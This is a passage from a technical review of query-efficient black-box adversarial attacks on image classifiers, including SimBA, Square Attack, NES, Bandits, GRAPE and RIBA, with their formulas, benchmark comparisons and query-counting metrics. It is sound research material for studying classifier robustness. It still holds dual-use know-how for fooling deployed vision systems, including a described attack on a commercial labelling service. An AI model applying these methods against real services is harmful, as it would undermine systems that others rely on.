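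δ = s(±q₁ ± q₂ ± … ± q_n).

The squared length of δ is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts plus the products between different directions. Those products are all zero because the directions are at right angles, and each part has a squared length of s². Therefore

‖δ‖₂² = ns², and ‖δ‖₂ = s√n.

Clipping the image to valid pixel values can only reduce its L2 distance from the original, so that distance is at most step size × √(accepted steps). With Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, SimBA's L2 distance is at most 1.0 after 25 accepted steps, 2.0 after 100 and 5.0 after 625.

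A smaller step size requires more queries but gives a smaller final change. If the effect of each step is proportional to its size, halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed for the same effect. The final L2 distance is then about 29 per cent lower, because (s/2)√(2n) = s√n/√2, where s is the original step size and n is the original number of steps.

The formula also gives a check on the published query counts. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SimBA used an average of 322 queries and reached an average L2 distance of 2.04. At a step size of 0.2, that distance takes about 104 accepted steps, or roughly three queries per accepted step. Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5 queries "per update". The formula may miss some accepted steps because of clipping, but probably not half of them, so their figure most likely counts every direction tried, including those SimBA rejected.

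### Pixels, waves and steps that can't be undone

The simplest set of directions is the pixel basis, in which each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. SimBA never uses a direction twice, so no value changes by more than the step size, and the L∞ distance equals the step size. A step size of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, so comparing SimBA with an L∞ attack requires a smaller step size.

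The other basis comes from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. Each direction is one wave, so a step changes many pixels slightly. A step of 0.2 along a wave that covers one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel by about 0.006 on average, or 1.6/255. Guo and colleagues began with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and added higher ones whenever these ran out.

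Low-frequency waves are more often useful than single pixels as search directions. On an ImageNet photograph, Guo and colleagues found that 98 per cent of wave directions lowered the true class's probability with one sign or the other, compared with 73 per cent of pixel directions. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median query count was 582 with waves and 944 with pixels. In targeted attacks waves again had the lower median, 4,854 against 7,038, but they failed on about 3 per cent of images while pixels succeeded on all of them, a drawback of the smaller search space that tiling shares. On CIFAR-10, waves needed more queries on average than pixels, 353 against 322.

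Waves may be close to the best single fixed basis for SimBA. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tested a basis built from the gradients of networks the attacker controls. This basis clearly beat the pixel basis but only matched well-tuned waves.

SimBA's main weakness is that it can't reverse an earlier step. If it brightens a pixel early on, darkening that pixel might work better 200 steps later, but SimBA has already used that direction, and the remaining directions are all orthogonal to it. The early step also keeps adding to the L2 distance from the original image. Under a distortion limit, the success rate therefore rises quickly and then levels off.

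Andriushchenko and colleagues compared SimBA with waves to their own Square Attack on ImageNet, with an L2 limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. SimBA succeeded on 64.5 per cent of images for Inception v3, 87.3 per cent for ResNet-50 and 92.1 per cent for VGG-16. Square Attack succeeded on 92.9, 99.3 and 99.2 per cent respectively. SimBA has no built-in distortion limit, so they counted its images as successes only if the final L2 distance was below 5. A smaller step size would probably have brought more images under the limit but used more queries.

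In the pixel basis, SimBA as published can also run out of directions before it reaches its query budget. It has one direction per input value and uses at most two queries on each, plus one on the original image, so it can use no more than 1,569 queries on MNIST and 6,145 on CIFAR-10.

### Square Attack

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2020, is a random search that can undo earlier changes. Its L∞ version searches only the corners of the permitted region, where every pixel value moves up or down by the full limit.

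In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) explain why corners are a good place to look. If the classifier's error changed linearly with each value, the worst image would always be at a corner, because each value would do most damage at one end of its range. Real classifiers aren't linear, but the approximation is good over small changes. When Moon and colleagues ran a white-box attack on a CIFAR-10 network until it converged, most values ended at one limit or the other.

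QuEry Attack later borrowed its stripes and squares from this attack, which applies them to a single image:

1. Start with the vertical stripes.
2. Read the side of the next square from a fixed schedule.
3. Place a square of that size at a random position, shift each of its colour channels by 2ε or −2ε, and clip the result.
4. Query the classifier, and keep the new image only if the margin falls.
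5. Stop when the margin is below zero; otherwise return to step 2.

The change is 2ε because each value's allowed range is 2ε wide. Suppose a pixel value was 0.50 in the original image, ε is 0.03, and the value is now 0.53. Subtracting 0.06 moves it to 0.47, the opposite limit. Adding 0.06 gives 0.59, which clipping returns to 0.53. A later square can move the value back.

The squares can also sit anywhere in the image, whereas tiling restricts changes to a fixed grid. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 4 × 4 square has 29 × 29 = 841 possible positions, compared with 64 on a grid of 4 × 4 tiles.

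Every pixel in the square changes in the same direction within each colour channel. This is a better guess than random noise because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. If all 49 pixels in a 7 × 7 square have the same one-unit effect on the margin, moving them together shifts it by 49 units, while moving each up or down at random typically shifts it by about 6 because most of the effects cancel. In ImageNet tests, uniformly coloured squares and the striped start both reduced the number of queries.

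The L2 version has to share a fixed total distance among all the pixels. It picks two windows at random, erases the change in one, and uses the freed distance to strengthen a new pattern in the other. Unlike SimBA, it can therefore keep improving after it reaches the distance limit.

### The schedule

The search starts with large squares, which make big changes, and later uses smaller ones to refine the image. As in QuEry Attack, a square's side length depends on p, the share of the image that the square covers. With a budget of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries.

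On a 32 × 32 image with p = 0.05, the first squares have sides of √(0.05 × 1,024) ≈ 7.2, rounded to 7 pixels. The first halving of p reduces the side to √25.6 ≈ 5.1, rounded to 5 pixels, and the next two reduce it to 4 and 3. Andriushchenko and colleagues used p = 0.05 for untargeted L∞ attacks on ImageNet but p = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so the squares in their CIFAR-10 tests were much larger than in this example.

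| Queries used | Side if p starts at 0.05 | Side if p starts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 50 | 4 | 9 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 1 |

With p = 0.3, the attack changes single pixels only for the last 2,000 queries of its budget, whereas with p = 0.05 it would do so for the last 8,000.

### What the convergence proof covers

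Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a simplified random search converges. Let g be the objective, x_t the image after t steps, and δ_t the random change proposed at step t. The proof makes these assumptions:

- g is smooth, so its gradient can't change faster than a constant L allows
- the search can move anywhere, with no distortion limit and no clipping
- the proposals average to zero, and their expected squared length is at most γ_t²C
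- for any direction v, the expected size of the overlap between δ_t and v is at least C̃γ_t‖v‖₂.

Here C and C̃ are positive constants and γ_t sets the size of the proposals. If γ_t = γ/√T for a search of T steps, then

min_t E‖∇g(x_t)‖₂ ≤ [2 / (γC̃√T)] × [g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²CL/2].

The left-hand side is the smallest expected gradient at any point in the search. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many queries.

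The proof relies on the search keeping only proposals that lower the objective. A proposal that overlaps with the gradient is as likely to point downhill as uphill, so the objective must keep falling on average while the gradient is large. Because the objective can't fall forever, the gradient must become small at some point.

A small gradient means only that tiny changes have little effect at that point in the search. The classifier may still give the right answer there, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

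The result also doesn't apply to Square Attack as people use it. The last assumption fails because the attack gives every pixel in a square the same sign. Imagine a chequerboard pattern of +1s and −1s. Any 2 × 2 square covers two of each, so its overlap with the pattern is exactly zero, and the attack can't detect progress in that direction with squares of that size. (The formula printed in the paper, (−1)^{kl} for row k and column l, doesn't produce a chequerboard; (−1)^{k+l} does.)

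The assumption holds for a variant that chooses each pixel's sign independently, but this variant needed about twice as many queries on ImageNet. Even this variant meets only the conditions on the proposals, because real attacks clip their images and many networks use functions that aren't smooth. The proof also needs smaller proposals as the search gets longer, while the attack's smallest change is always one pixel moved by 2ε. The theorem supports random search in principle, but the main evidence for Square Attack is its measured performance.

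### How much tuning the attack needs

The attack is random, so its results could depend on the seed. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it with ten different seeds on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 and an L∞ limit of 0.05. Every run succeeded on every image, with an average of 72 ± 2 queries and a median of 11 ± 1. Under an L2 limit of 5, the average was 638 ± 12 queries. Results varied more on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, where the L∞ average was 299 ± 47 queries.

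They also tried starting values of p from 0.0125 to 0.4 on the same ImageNet network. The attack always succeeded, with an average below 140 queries and a median below 20 at every starting value, although a poor choice could nearly double the average. This test used only one undefended network, on which the attack is very easy.

The claim that there is little to tune is weaker across tasks. Besides p = 0.05 and 0.3, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 0.01 for targeted L∞ attacks, 0.1 for untargeted L2 attacks and 0.8 for two defended MNIST networks. They also replaced the margin with another objective for targeted attacks. Their settings worked well, but an attacker who reuses them benefits from tuning that others have already done.

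Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) make this criticism in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced the fixed schedule with a small neural network that sets the size of each square from the number of queries used and the share of recent proposals that succeeded. A second network chooses the colours. The size controller works on the same principle as the one-fifth rule in evolution strategies. They trained the controllers on one defended CIFAR-10 network with white-box access, then used them in black-box attacks on other networks. The learned controllers lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 networks by up to 5.6 per cent more than the hand-designed schedules did, and by up to 20 per cent more on other datasets.

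On undefended networks the exact schedule seems to matter less. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, tried two other lists of halving points on three ImageNet networks. Average queries ranged from 5 per cent below the baseline to 25 per cent above it. Wang also tested several squares per query, which made the attack worse. On ResNet-50, the average rose from 78 queries with one square to 194 with sixteen. The attack keeps or rejects all the squares in a proposal together, so it loses the helpful ones unless they outweigh the harmful ones. This supports testing one change at a time.

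### Searching blocks systematically

Two other attacks also hold a single perturbation at the corners of the L∞ region but choose their changes in a more orderly way. Moon and colleagues' attack, usually called Parsimonious, divides the image into blocks and starts with every block at −ε. On CIFAR-10 it uses 4 × 4 blocks in each colour channel. It then works greedily:

1. Measure how much the classifier's error rises when each block changes to +ε.
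2. Take the block with the largest gain, measure it again in the current image, and change it if it still leads.
3. Continue until no remaining block has a positive gain, then test whether changing any block back to −ε helps.
4. Split each block into four smaller ones and repeat.

The attack saves queries by remeasuring only the block at the top of the list. This shortcut is exact if a block's gain can only shrink as other blocks change, because an old measurement is then never too low. Moon and colleagues show that this condition can fail for classifiers. In their two-pixel example, changing the second pixel gains 0.57 on its own but 1.43 after the first pixel has changed. The shortcut can therefore overlook a block that has become valuable, although the attack still works well in practice. The attack's only setting is the initial block size. It handles blocks in batches of 64 so that it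 can start making changes before measuring them all.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which starts with large groups of values instead. It randomly assigns +ε or −ε to every value, then reverses all the signs at once. If the error doesn't rise, it restores the previous signs. It then does the same for each half of the values, each quarter, and so on down to single values. A reversal succeeds when the values it improves outweigh those it makes worse, so one query can correct thousands of signs.

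If every value matters equally, and the starting signs are right in the first half of the image and wrong in the second, SignHunter can find all the correct signs in three queries. A full pass takes up to 8,191 reversals for a CIFAR-10 image, more than the 3,073 queries needed to test the values one by one, but most attacks succeed long before the pass ends. If the error changes almost linearly, a full pass is guaranteed to do at least as well as a single white-box step that moves every value by ε in the direction of its gradient.

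SignHunter has no settings to tune. It works by keeping or undoing changes to one image, but Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe it as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient, so it belongs partly with the gradient-estimating attacks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared all three attacks on Inception v3 with ImageNet images, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Success rates were similar, at 98.5 per cent for Parsimonious, 99.0 per cent for SignHunter and 99.7 per cent for Square Attack, but successful attacks took an average of 722, 471 and 197 queries respectively. The comparison with Parsimonious is less exact because its figures come from Moon and colleagues' own tests on a larger set of images. The attacks also differ in their starting images and objectives, so the gap in query counts can't be attributed to random placement alone.

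### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use SimBA and Square Attack as standard points of comparison. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls SimBA a strong baseline, and *Random Logit Scaling* describes Square Attack as very powerful and query-efficient. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) uses Square Attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, to represent one person acting alone against a platform's classifier. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses Square Attack's random squares in a population method with ten candidates.

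SimBA lowers the true class's probability without favouring any particular wrong class, so successive steps may favour different ones, as Tariolle and Yger (2026) point out in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. They let SimBA run briefly, then made it raise the probability of whichever wrong class was leading. On 100 ImageNet photographs with an L∞ limit of 8/255, this raised its success rate against ResNet-50 from 43 to 70 per cent. The same change did not help Square Attack with its usual margin objective, which already tracks the leading wrong class.

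A newer attack, RIBA, needed fewer queries than Square Attack or SimBA on CIFAR-10. It trains a small model during each attack to predict which perturbations will work. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, tested it on all 9,498 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. RIBA needed an average of 107 queries, compared with 147 for Square Attack and 233 for SimBA, and all three succeeded on more than 99.8 per cent of images. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 but ran the older attacks with their suggested settings, so some of RIBA's lead may come from tuning.

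## The case for estimating gradients or modelling the scores

Random search uses each answer only to accept or reject a change, but the scores also show how much the change helped or hurt. Attacks that estimate gradients use this extra information. They compare the scores of nearby images to estimate which direction reduces the margin, then move every pixel value in that direction at once. White-box attacks often succeed in a few such steps, so even a rough estimate could save more queries than it uses. Other attacks fit a statistical model to the scores collected so far and use it to choose the next image to query.

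### Measuring one value at a time

Let F(x) be the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, such as the margin, and let e_i be a perturbation that changes only value i, by one unit. For a small number h,

F(x + he_i) ≈ F(x) + hg_i + ½h²c_i

F(x − he_i) ≈ F(x) − hg_i + ½h²c_i,

where g_i is the slope for that value and c_i is the curvature. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the slope:

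g_i ≈ [F(x + he_i) − F(x − he_i)] / 2h.

The error is proportional to h², whereas comparing one changed image with the original gives an error proportional to h. The more accurate method needs two queries per value, so a full gradient takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries on MNIST and 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 on CIFAR-10. A hundred steps on one CIFAR-10 image would take 614,400 queries.

ZOO uses coordinate descent, so it doesn't need a full gradient before changing the image. In each round, it picks a few values at random, measures their slopes and adjusts them. Chen and colleagues used 128 values per round and h = 0.0001, so they updated the image after every 256 queries. They set the size of each change with Adam, a rule from neural-network training that averages past slopes.

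In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on every image with an average L2 distance of 0.20. The white-box attack it copies, which uses exact gradients, averaged 0.18. Estimated gradients can therefore work nearly as well as exact ones, but ZOO's weakness is the number of queries it needs to estimate them.

### Natural evolution strategies

An attacker can also measure slopes along random directions that change every value together. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, did this with natural evolution strategies (NES). The attack draws n random perturbations u_1, …, u_n, each a list of independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It adds and subtracts each one at a small scale σ, and calculates

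ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ_i [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] u_i.

Each difference is about 2σ times the overlap between u_i and the true gradient g, so ĝ is roughly the average of (u_i · g)u_i. The expected value of that average is g, because the entries of u_i are independent and have variance 1. The attack then moves every value by a fixed amount η and clips the result to the distortion limit:

x ← clip(x − η sign(ĝ)).

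A single estimate is inaccurate. The cosine similarity between ĝ and g, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, is roughly √(n / (n + d)), where d is the number of values. With 50 queries (n = 25) on a CIFAR-10 image, the similarity is only about 0.09.

A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough to fool a classifier. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues took the true gradients of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, kept a random 20 per cent of the signs and replaced the rest with random ones. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60 per cent of all the signs were correct. One step of 0.05 in the resulting direction still fooled the classifier on more than 60 per cent of the images.

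In the 2017 tests, NES made targeted attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a query limit of one million. It succeeded on 99.6 per cent of them and used a mean of 4,910 queries, fewer than ZOO's formula requires to estimate one full gradient.

### Evolution or gradient estimation?

NES comes from evolutionary computation, and its random samples resemble a population. The attack combines the samples' scores into one gradient estimate, discards the samples without breeding new candidates from them, and takes the same kind of step as a white-box attack. Ilyas and colleagues describe their version of NES as finite differences along random directions.

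Other researchers disagree about how to classify NES. Krone and colleagues list it with ZOO among the gradient-estimating attacks, while Tu and colleagues treat it as separate because of its evolutionary step.

Whether NES is labelled evolutionary or gradient estimation can decide which approach a comparison favours. Gradient estimation is the better label because NES uses its queries to estimate a gradient. In the tests by Tu and colleagues, ZOO needed two to five times as many queries to first succeed on CIFAR-10 as NES needed in 2017. This compares two ways of estimating a gradient, but it would look like a clear win for evolution if NES were labelled evolutionary. GenAttack's small lead over NES on ImageNet is evidence for evolution only if NES is labelled gradient estimation.

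### Searching fewer values and remembering the last gradient

The similarity formula shows why tiling helps these attacks. With the 192 values of a tiled CIFAR-10 image, the same 50 queries give a similarity of about 0.34, measured within the smaller space, instead of 0.09.

AutoZOOM relies heavily on this. It estimates the gradient from a single random direction u of length 1:

ĝ = b × [F(x + βu) − F(x)] / β × u,

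where β is a small distance and b is a scaling factor. Each step costs two queries. After the first success, the attack averages several directions to shrink the distortion, though Tu and colleagues found little benefit beyond four. It searches a small perturbation and enlarges it to the size of the image. Without that reduction, it couldn't fool the ImageNet classifier within 200,000 queries.

AutoZOOM is close to random search when it samples only one direction per step. The main differences are that it moves the opposite way when a change raises the attack loss, moves further when the loss changes more, and uses Adam to carry information from one step to the next.

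The Bandits attack in *Prior Convictions* makes more use of earlier steps. Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But an attacker does know that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, which tiling already uses, and that the gradient changes little between steps. Successive gradients along the path of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

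Bandits therefore keeps a running estimate v of the best direction, stored as tiles, and updates it at each step:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two variations, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small number.
2. Move the image slightly along each variation and query both results.
3. Shift v towards the variation that lowered F more, by an amount proportional to the difference.
4. Move the image along the new v.

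The update costs two queries, and v keeps what the attack learned from all the earlier ones. Ilyas and colleagues compared the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10,000 queries, after tuning each one. These are the L∞ results for Inception v3:

| Attack | Failures | Mean queries on images that NES fooled |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandits without tiling | 11.6% | 1,214 |
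| Bandits with tiling | 4.6% | 703 |

Reusing earlier gradient estimates halved the failures, and tiling more than halved them again. Bandits with and without tiling differ only in whether they use neighbouring pixels, so the second drop is good evidence that this extra information saves queries, at least on large photographs.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation models the score, usually with a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every perturbation, including those the attacker hasn't tried. It assumes that similar perturbations have similar scores.

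Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, and the attacker measures a score of −0.5 at one point. If the model's correlation between that point and a nearby one is 0.8, the prediction for the nearby point becomes 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, and the variance there falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. At a distant point with no correlation to the measured one, the prediction and variance don't change.

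The attacker then chooses the next query using an acquisition function, which balances low predicted scores against high uncertainty. A common one, expected improvement, calculates the average amount by which a new point would beat the best score so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero. After each query the attacker updates the model and repeats the calculation.

Bayesian optimization suits problems with few variables and expensive queries, but an image has thousands of variables. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) calls a direct search of a full ImageNet photograph practically infeasible, so it first reduces the number of values to search. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies Bayesian optimization to label-only attacks. It searches 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 values and converts them into a perturbation 224 pixels wide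 with an inverse Fourier transform, which builds an image out of waves.

### The GRAPE experiments

Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, tried to make Bayesian optimisation work without such a small search space. Their attack, released in August 2026, models only the area around the current image. A Gaussian process for the score also implies one for its gradient, so ordinary queries can reduce the uncertainty about which way is downhill. After ten random queries, GRAPE repeats two stages:

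1. Make five queries chosen to reduce the uncertainty about the gradient as much as possible.
2. Take up to 30 steps, updating the model after each one, in the direction with the largest expected fall in the margin, assuming that it falls at all.

An earlier method, MPD, moves in the direction most likely to lower the score. Suwandi and Yin object that this can favour safe but tiny gains. A slope of −2 with a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 each have a 97.7 per cent chance of leading downhill, but the first is expected to lower the score ten times as fast.

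GRAPE's own rule errs the other way, because it ignores the chance of going uphill. A direction with an expected slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 scores about 2.4 under the rule, while the first direction above scores about 2.1. GRAPE would therefore choose a direction with even odds of going uphill over a near-certain gain. This may help it explore, but it isn't obviously the better choice.

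Suwandi and Yin ran untargeted attacks using logits. They allowed 2,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST, and 4,000 queries and a limit of 0.2 on CIFAR-10. A failed attack counts as using the full query budget. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs for GRAPE and some competing methods. TuRBO searches within regions that grow after successes and shrink after failures, and NeST-BO also models curvature.

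| Method | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,971 ± 498 | 3,222 ± 662 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 1,589 ± 271 | 2,563 ± 436 |
| TuRBO | 1,143 ± 192 | 1,239 ± 191 |
| MPD | 827 ± 128 | 1,338 ± 236 |
| NeST-BO | 719 ± 136 | 1,123 ± 197 |
| GRAPE | 216 ± 42 | 341 ± 53 |

GRAPE needed about a third as many queries as the next-best method. However, part of its advantage over MPD comes from its steps, which were ten times as long. When Suwandi and Yin shortened them to MPD's length, GRAPE needed 392 queries on MNIST, and its advantage fell from 3.8 times to 2.1 times.

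The table also gives a standard deviation of 498 queries for the random sampling baseline on MNIST, over ten runs with a mean of 1,971. If no run can exceed 2,000 queries, the standard deviation can't be above about 250, so either the budget or the figure is wrong.

The larger problem is that GRAPE was compared only with Bayesian methods and plain random sampling. Its CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 0.2 is far above the usual 8/255, and it searches 1,024 values instead of 3,072, both of which should make the attack easier. Yet Krone and colleagues found that Square Attack needed an average of only 147 queries against the same type of network at 8/255. The two groups trained their own networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no reason to think that GRAPE would beat Square Attack.

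### An attack inspired by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. In RIBA, which Krone and colleagues released in September 2026, the action is a perturbation and the reward is

log(highest probability of a wrong class) − log(probability of the true class).

This is the margin in logits with its sign reversed. The attack's actor holds a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel value and draws perturbations from them. Its critic is a very small neural network that predicts the reward of a perturbation. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times using past results, then updates the actor 120 times using the critic's predictions, all without making another query.

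For a CIFAR-10 image, the critic has about 18,400 parameters, and a typical attack fits them to only about a hundred scores. That few scores can't make the critic an accurate model of the classifier, but like a rough gradient estimate, it only has to give a useful direction.

RIBA's lead over Square Attack on CIFAR-10 didn't fully carry over to ImageNet. Krone and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, and averaged over successful attacks only.

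| Network | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack had the lower mean query count on both networks. RIBA had the lower median on ViT-B/16, a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On the hardest 5 per cent of images for Inception v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. Learning from past scores seems to help most when an attack lasts long enough to collect many of them.

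RIBA can also test several perturbations at once. On CIFAR-10, batches of eight reduced the number of calls to the classifier from 107 to 24. This saves time but uses more queries, 192 (24 × 8) instead of 107.

### Training that the query count leaves out

RIBA needs no training before the attack. It starts a new actor and critic for each image, and its five random starting perturbations each use one query. Tuning its settings took separate work, and Krone and colleagues reused nearly all of those settings on ImageNet.

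Some other attacks do much of their learning in advance. One version of AutoZOOM enlarges its perturbations with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. The autoencoder is trained on other images without querying the target, so the query count excludes its training. On ImageNet, this version needed a mean of 13,525 queries, only 5 per cent fewer than the 14,229 needed with simple enlargement, although it helped more on CIFAR-10. Tu and colleagues recommend simple enlargement for testing classifiers because it needs no training.

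*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) introduced P-BO, which needs a substitute network to start. It uses the substitute's error as the first guess for its Gaussian process and adjusts the weight of that guess in case the substitute is misleading. A low query count for P-BO therefore applies to an attacker who already has a useful network, and a fair comparison would give the other attacks access to the same network.

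If training requires queries to the target, the number of queries per image depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter. Krone and colleagues cite two reinforcement-learning attacks, RLAB and QTRL, that have a separate training phase. Training that used 100,000 queries would add 100 queries per image for an attacker with 1,000 images and 10,000 for an attacker with ten.

### Masked gradients and noisy scores

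The main objection, raised by supporters of evolutionary attacks, is that small differences in score are easy to spoil. Some defences mask the gradient by making the scores almost flat around each image, and a service can add noise to its scores or round them. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, ZOO's formula with h = 0.0001 gives a slope with an error of about 0.001 / (√2 × 0.0001) ≈ 7. The true slope of a probability for a single pixel is usually far smaller. If the service instead rounds to three decimal places, both queries will usually return the same number and the estimated slope will be zero.

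The attacker can reduce the error from the noise by taking larger steps. With h = 0.01, it falls to 0.07, but the estimate then averages over a wider area and may miss curvature. Random directions also help, because a direction that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes the score about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as much as moving a typical single value, given the same typical change per value. Averaging more queries also reduces the noise, but halving the error takes four times as many queries.

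NES can also handle flat scores, because it estimates the slope of the average score over images near x, and that average can slope even where the score itself changes in steps. Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea in their label-only attack of 2018. They added random noise to many copies of the image, recorded how highly the classifier ranked the target class for each copy, and followed the gradient of the average. They also made Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers as a dog, even though the service returned scores for only some labels and those scores were neither probabilities nor logits.

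These results show that gradient estimation can work with poor scores, but the label-only attack needed millions of queries. Noise can also mislead random search, which compares two scores as well. But Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels by the largest amount allowed, so noise is less likely to spoil its comparisons than those of an estimator that takes tiny steps.

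## Counting queries when some attacks fail

Papers on black-box attacks use "average queries" for several different quantities. Krone and colleagues average over successful attacks only, while Tariolle and Yger also report an average that counts every failed attack as using the full query budget. When attacks succeed on different shares of the images, the choice of average can determine which attack appears to need fewer queries.

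As before, M is the number of correctly classified test images and q_i the number of queries needed to fool image i. Let B be the query budget and s the number of images the attack fools within it, so the success rate is S = s/M. The usual measures are:

- mean over successes: (1/s) Σ q_i, summed over the s fooled images
- charged mean, which charges each failure the full budget: (1/M) Σ min(q_i, B), summed over all M images
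- median over successes: the middle value of q_i among the s fooled images
- median over all images: the smallest budget at which the attack has fooled half of the M images
- common-image mean: (1/|C|) Σ q_i, summed over the set C of images that every attack in the comparison fooled.

Most papers print the success rate and the mean over successes, which is enough to work out the charged mean:

charged mean = S × (mean over successes) + (1 − S) × B.

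### Square Attack and SimBA on one network

The choice of measure matters greatly in the L2 tests on Inception v3 by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who compared three attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries. Square Attack failed on 7.1 per cent of images, Bandits on 9.8 per cent and SimBA on 35.5 per cent.

| Measure | Square Attack | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 1,100 | 651 |
| Charged mean | 1,732 | 3,970 |
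| Common-image mean | 352 | 647 |
| Median over successes | 385 | 564 |
| Common-image median | 181 | 552 |

With each failed attack counted as 10,000 queries, the formula gives a mean of 0.929 × 1,100 + 0.071 × 10,000 ≈ 1,732 for Square Attack and 0.645 × 651 + 0.355 × 10,000 ≈ 3,970 for SimBA. SimBA has the lower mean over successful attacks, which leaves out the 35.5% of its attacks that failed, but it does worse on every other measure.

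The mean over successes is the average number of queries a successful attack uses. It doesn't help an attacker choose between SimBA and Square Attack, because nobody knows in advance which images SimBA will succeed on. It also penalizes Square Attack for succeeding on difficult images, since each one raises its mean, while SimBA's failures on the same images are left out of its mean.

Andriushchenko and colleagues recognised this bias and recalculated the averages using only the images that all three attacks fooled. On these images, Square Attack was faster, averaging 352 queries to SimBA's 647. SimBA's mean over all the images it fooled was almost the same, at 651, which suggests that the other attacks fooled nearly every image that SimBA did. If so, Square Attack averaged about 2,800 queries on the other images it fooled, which made up 28 per cent of all those tested and raised its overall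 mean to 1,100.

However, the common-image mean leaves out those hard cases. It covers at most 64.5 per cent of the images, which is the weakest attack's success rate. Adding an even weaker attack to the comparison would shrink the set further and probably lower the means for both Square Attack and SimBA, even though neither attack had changed.

The charged mean is the average number of queries per image for an attacker who tries every image and gives up on any that isn't fooled within 10,000 queries. For an attacker who needs a certain number of fooled images and doesn't care which ones, the relevant figure is the total number of queries divided by the number of successes, which equals the charged mean divided by S. This is about 1,864 queries per fooled image for Square Attack and 6,155 for SimBA.

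Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, use the same ratio to compare optimisation algorithms in general. They interpret it as the number of function evaluations needed if an algorithm is restarted until it succeeds, which assumes that the test problems are similar enough to count as repetitions of one problem. Images vary too much in difficulty for this assumption to hold. The ratio is therefore better suited to an attacker who moves on to a new image after each failure than to one who retries the same image.

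### How the budget affects the charged mean

If the budget in this test had been 20,000 queries and neither attack had fooled any more images, the charged means would have risen to about 2,442 for Square Attack and 7,520 for SimBA, more than doubling the gap between them. A charged mean is therefore hard to interpret without its budget, and it can't be used to compare two papers with different budgets.

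Counting the full query budget for each failed attack also overstates SimBA's query use. SimBA makes no further progress once it reaches the L2 limit of 5, so a sensible attacker would stop there. At a step size of 0.2, reaching the limit takes 625 accepted steps, or roughly 1,000 queries at one or two per step.

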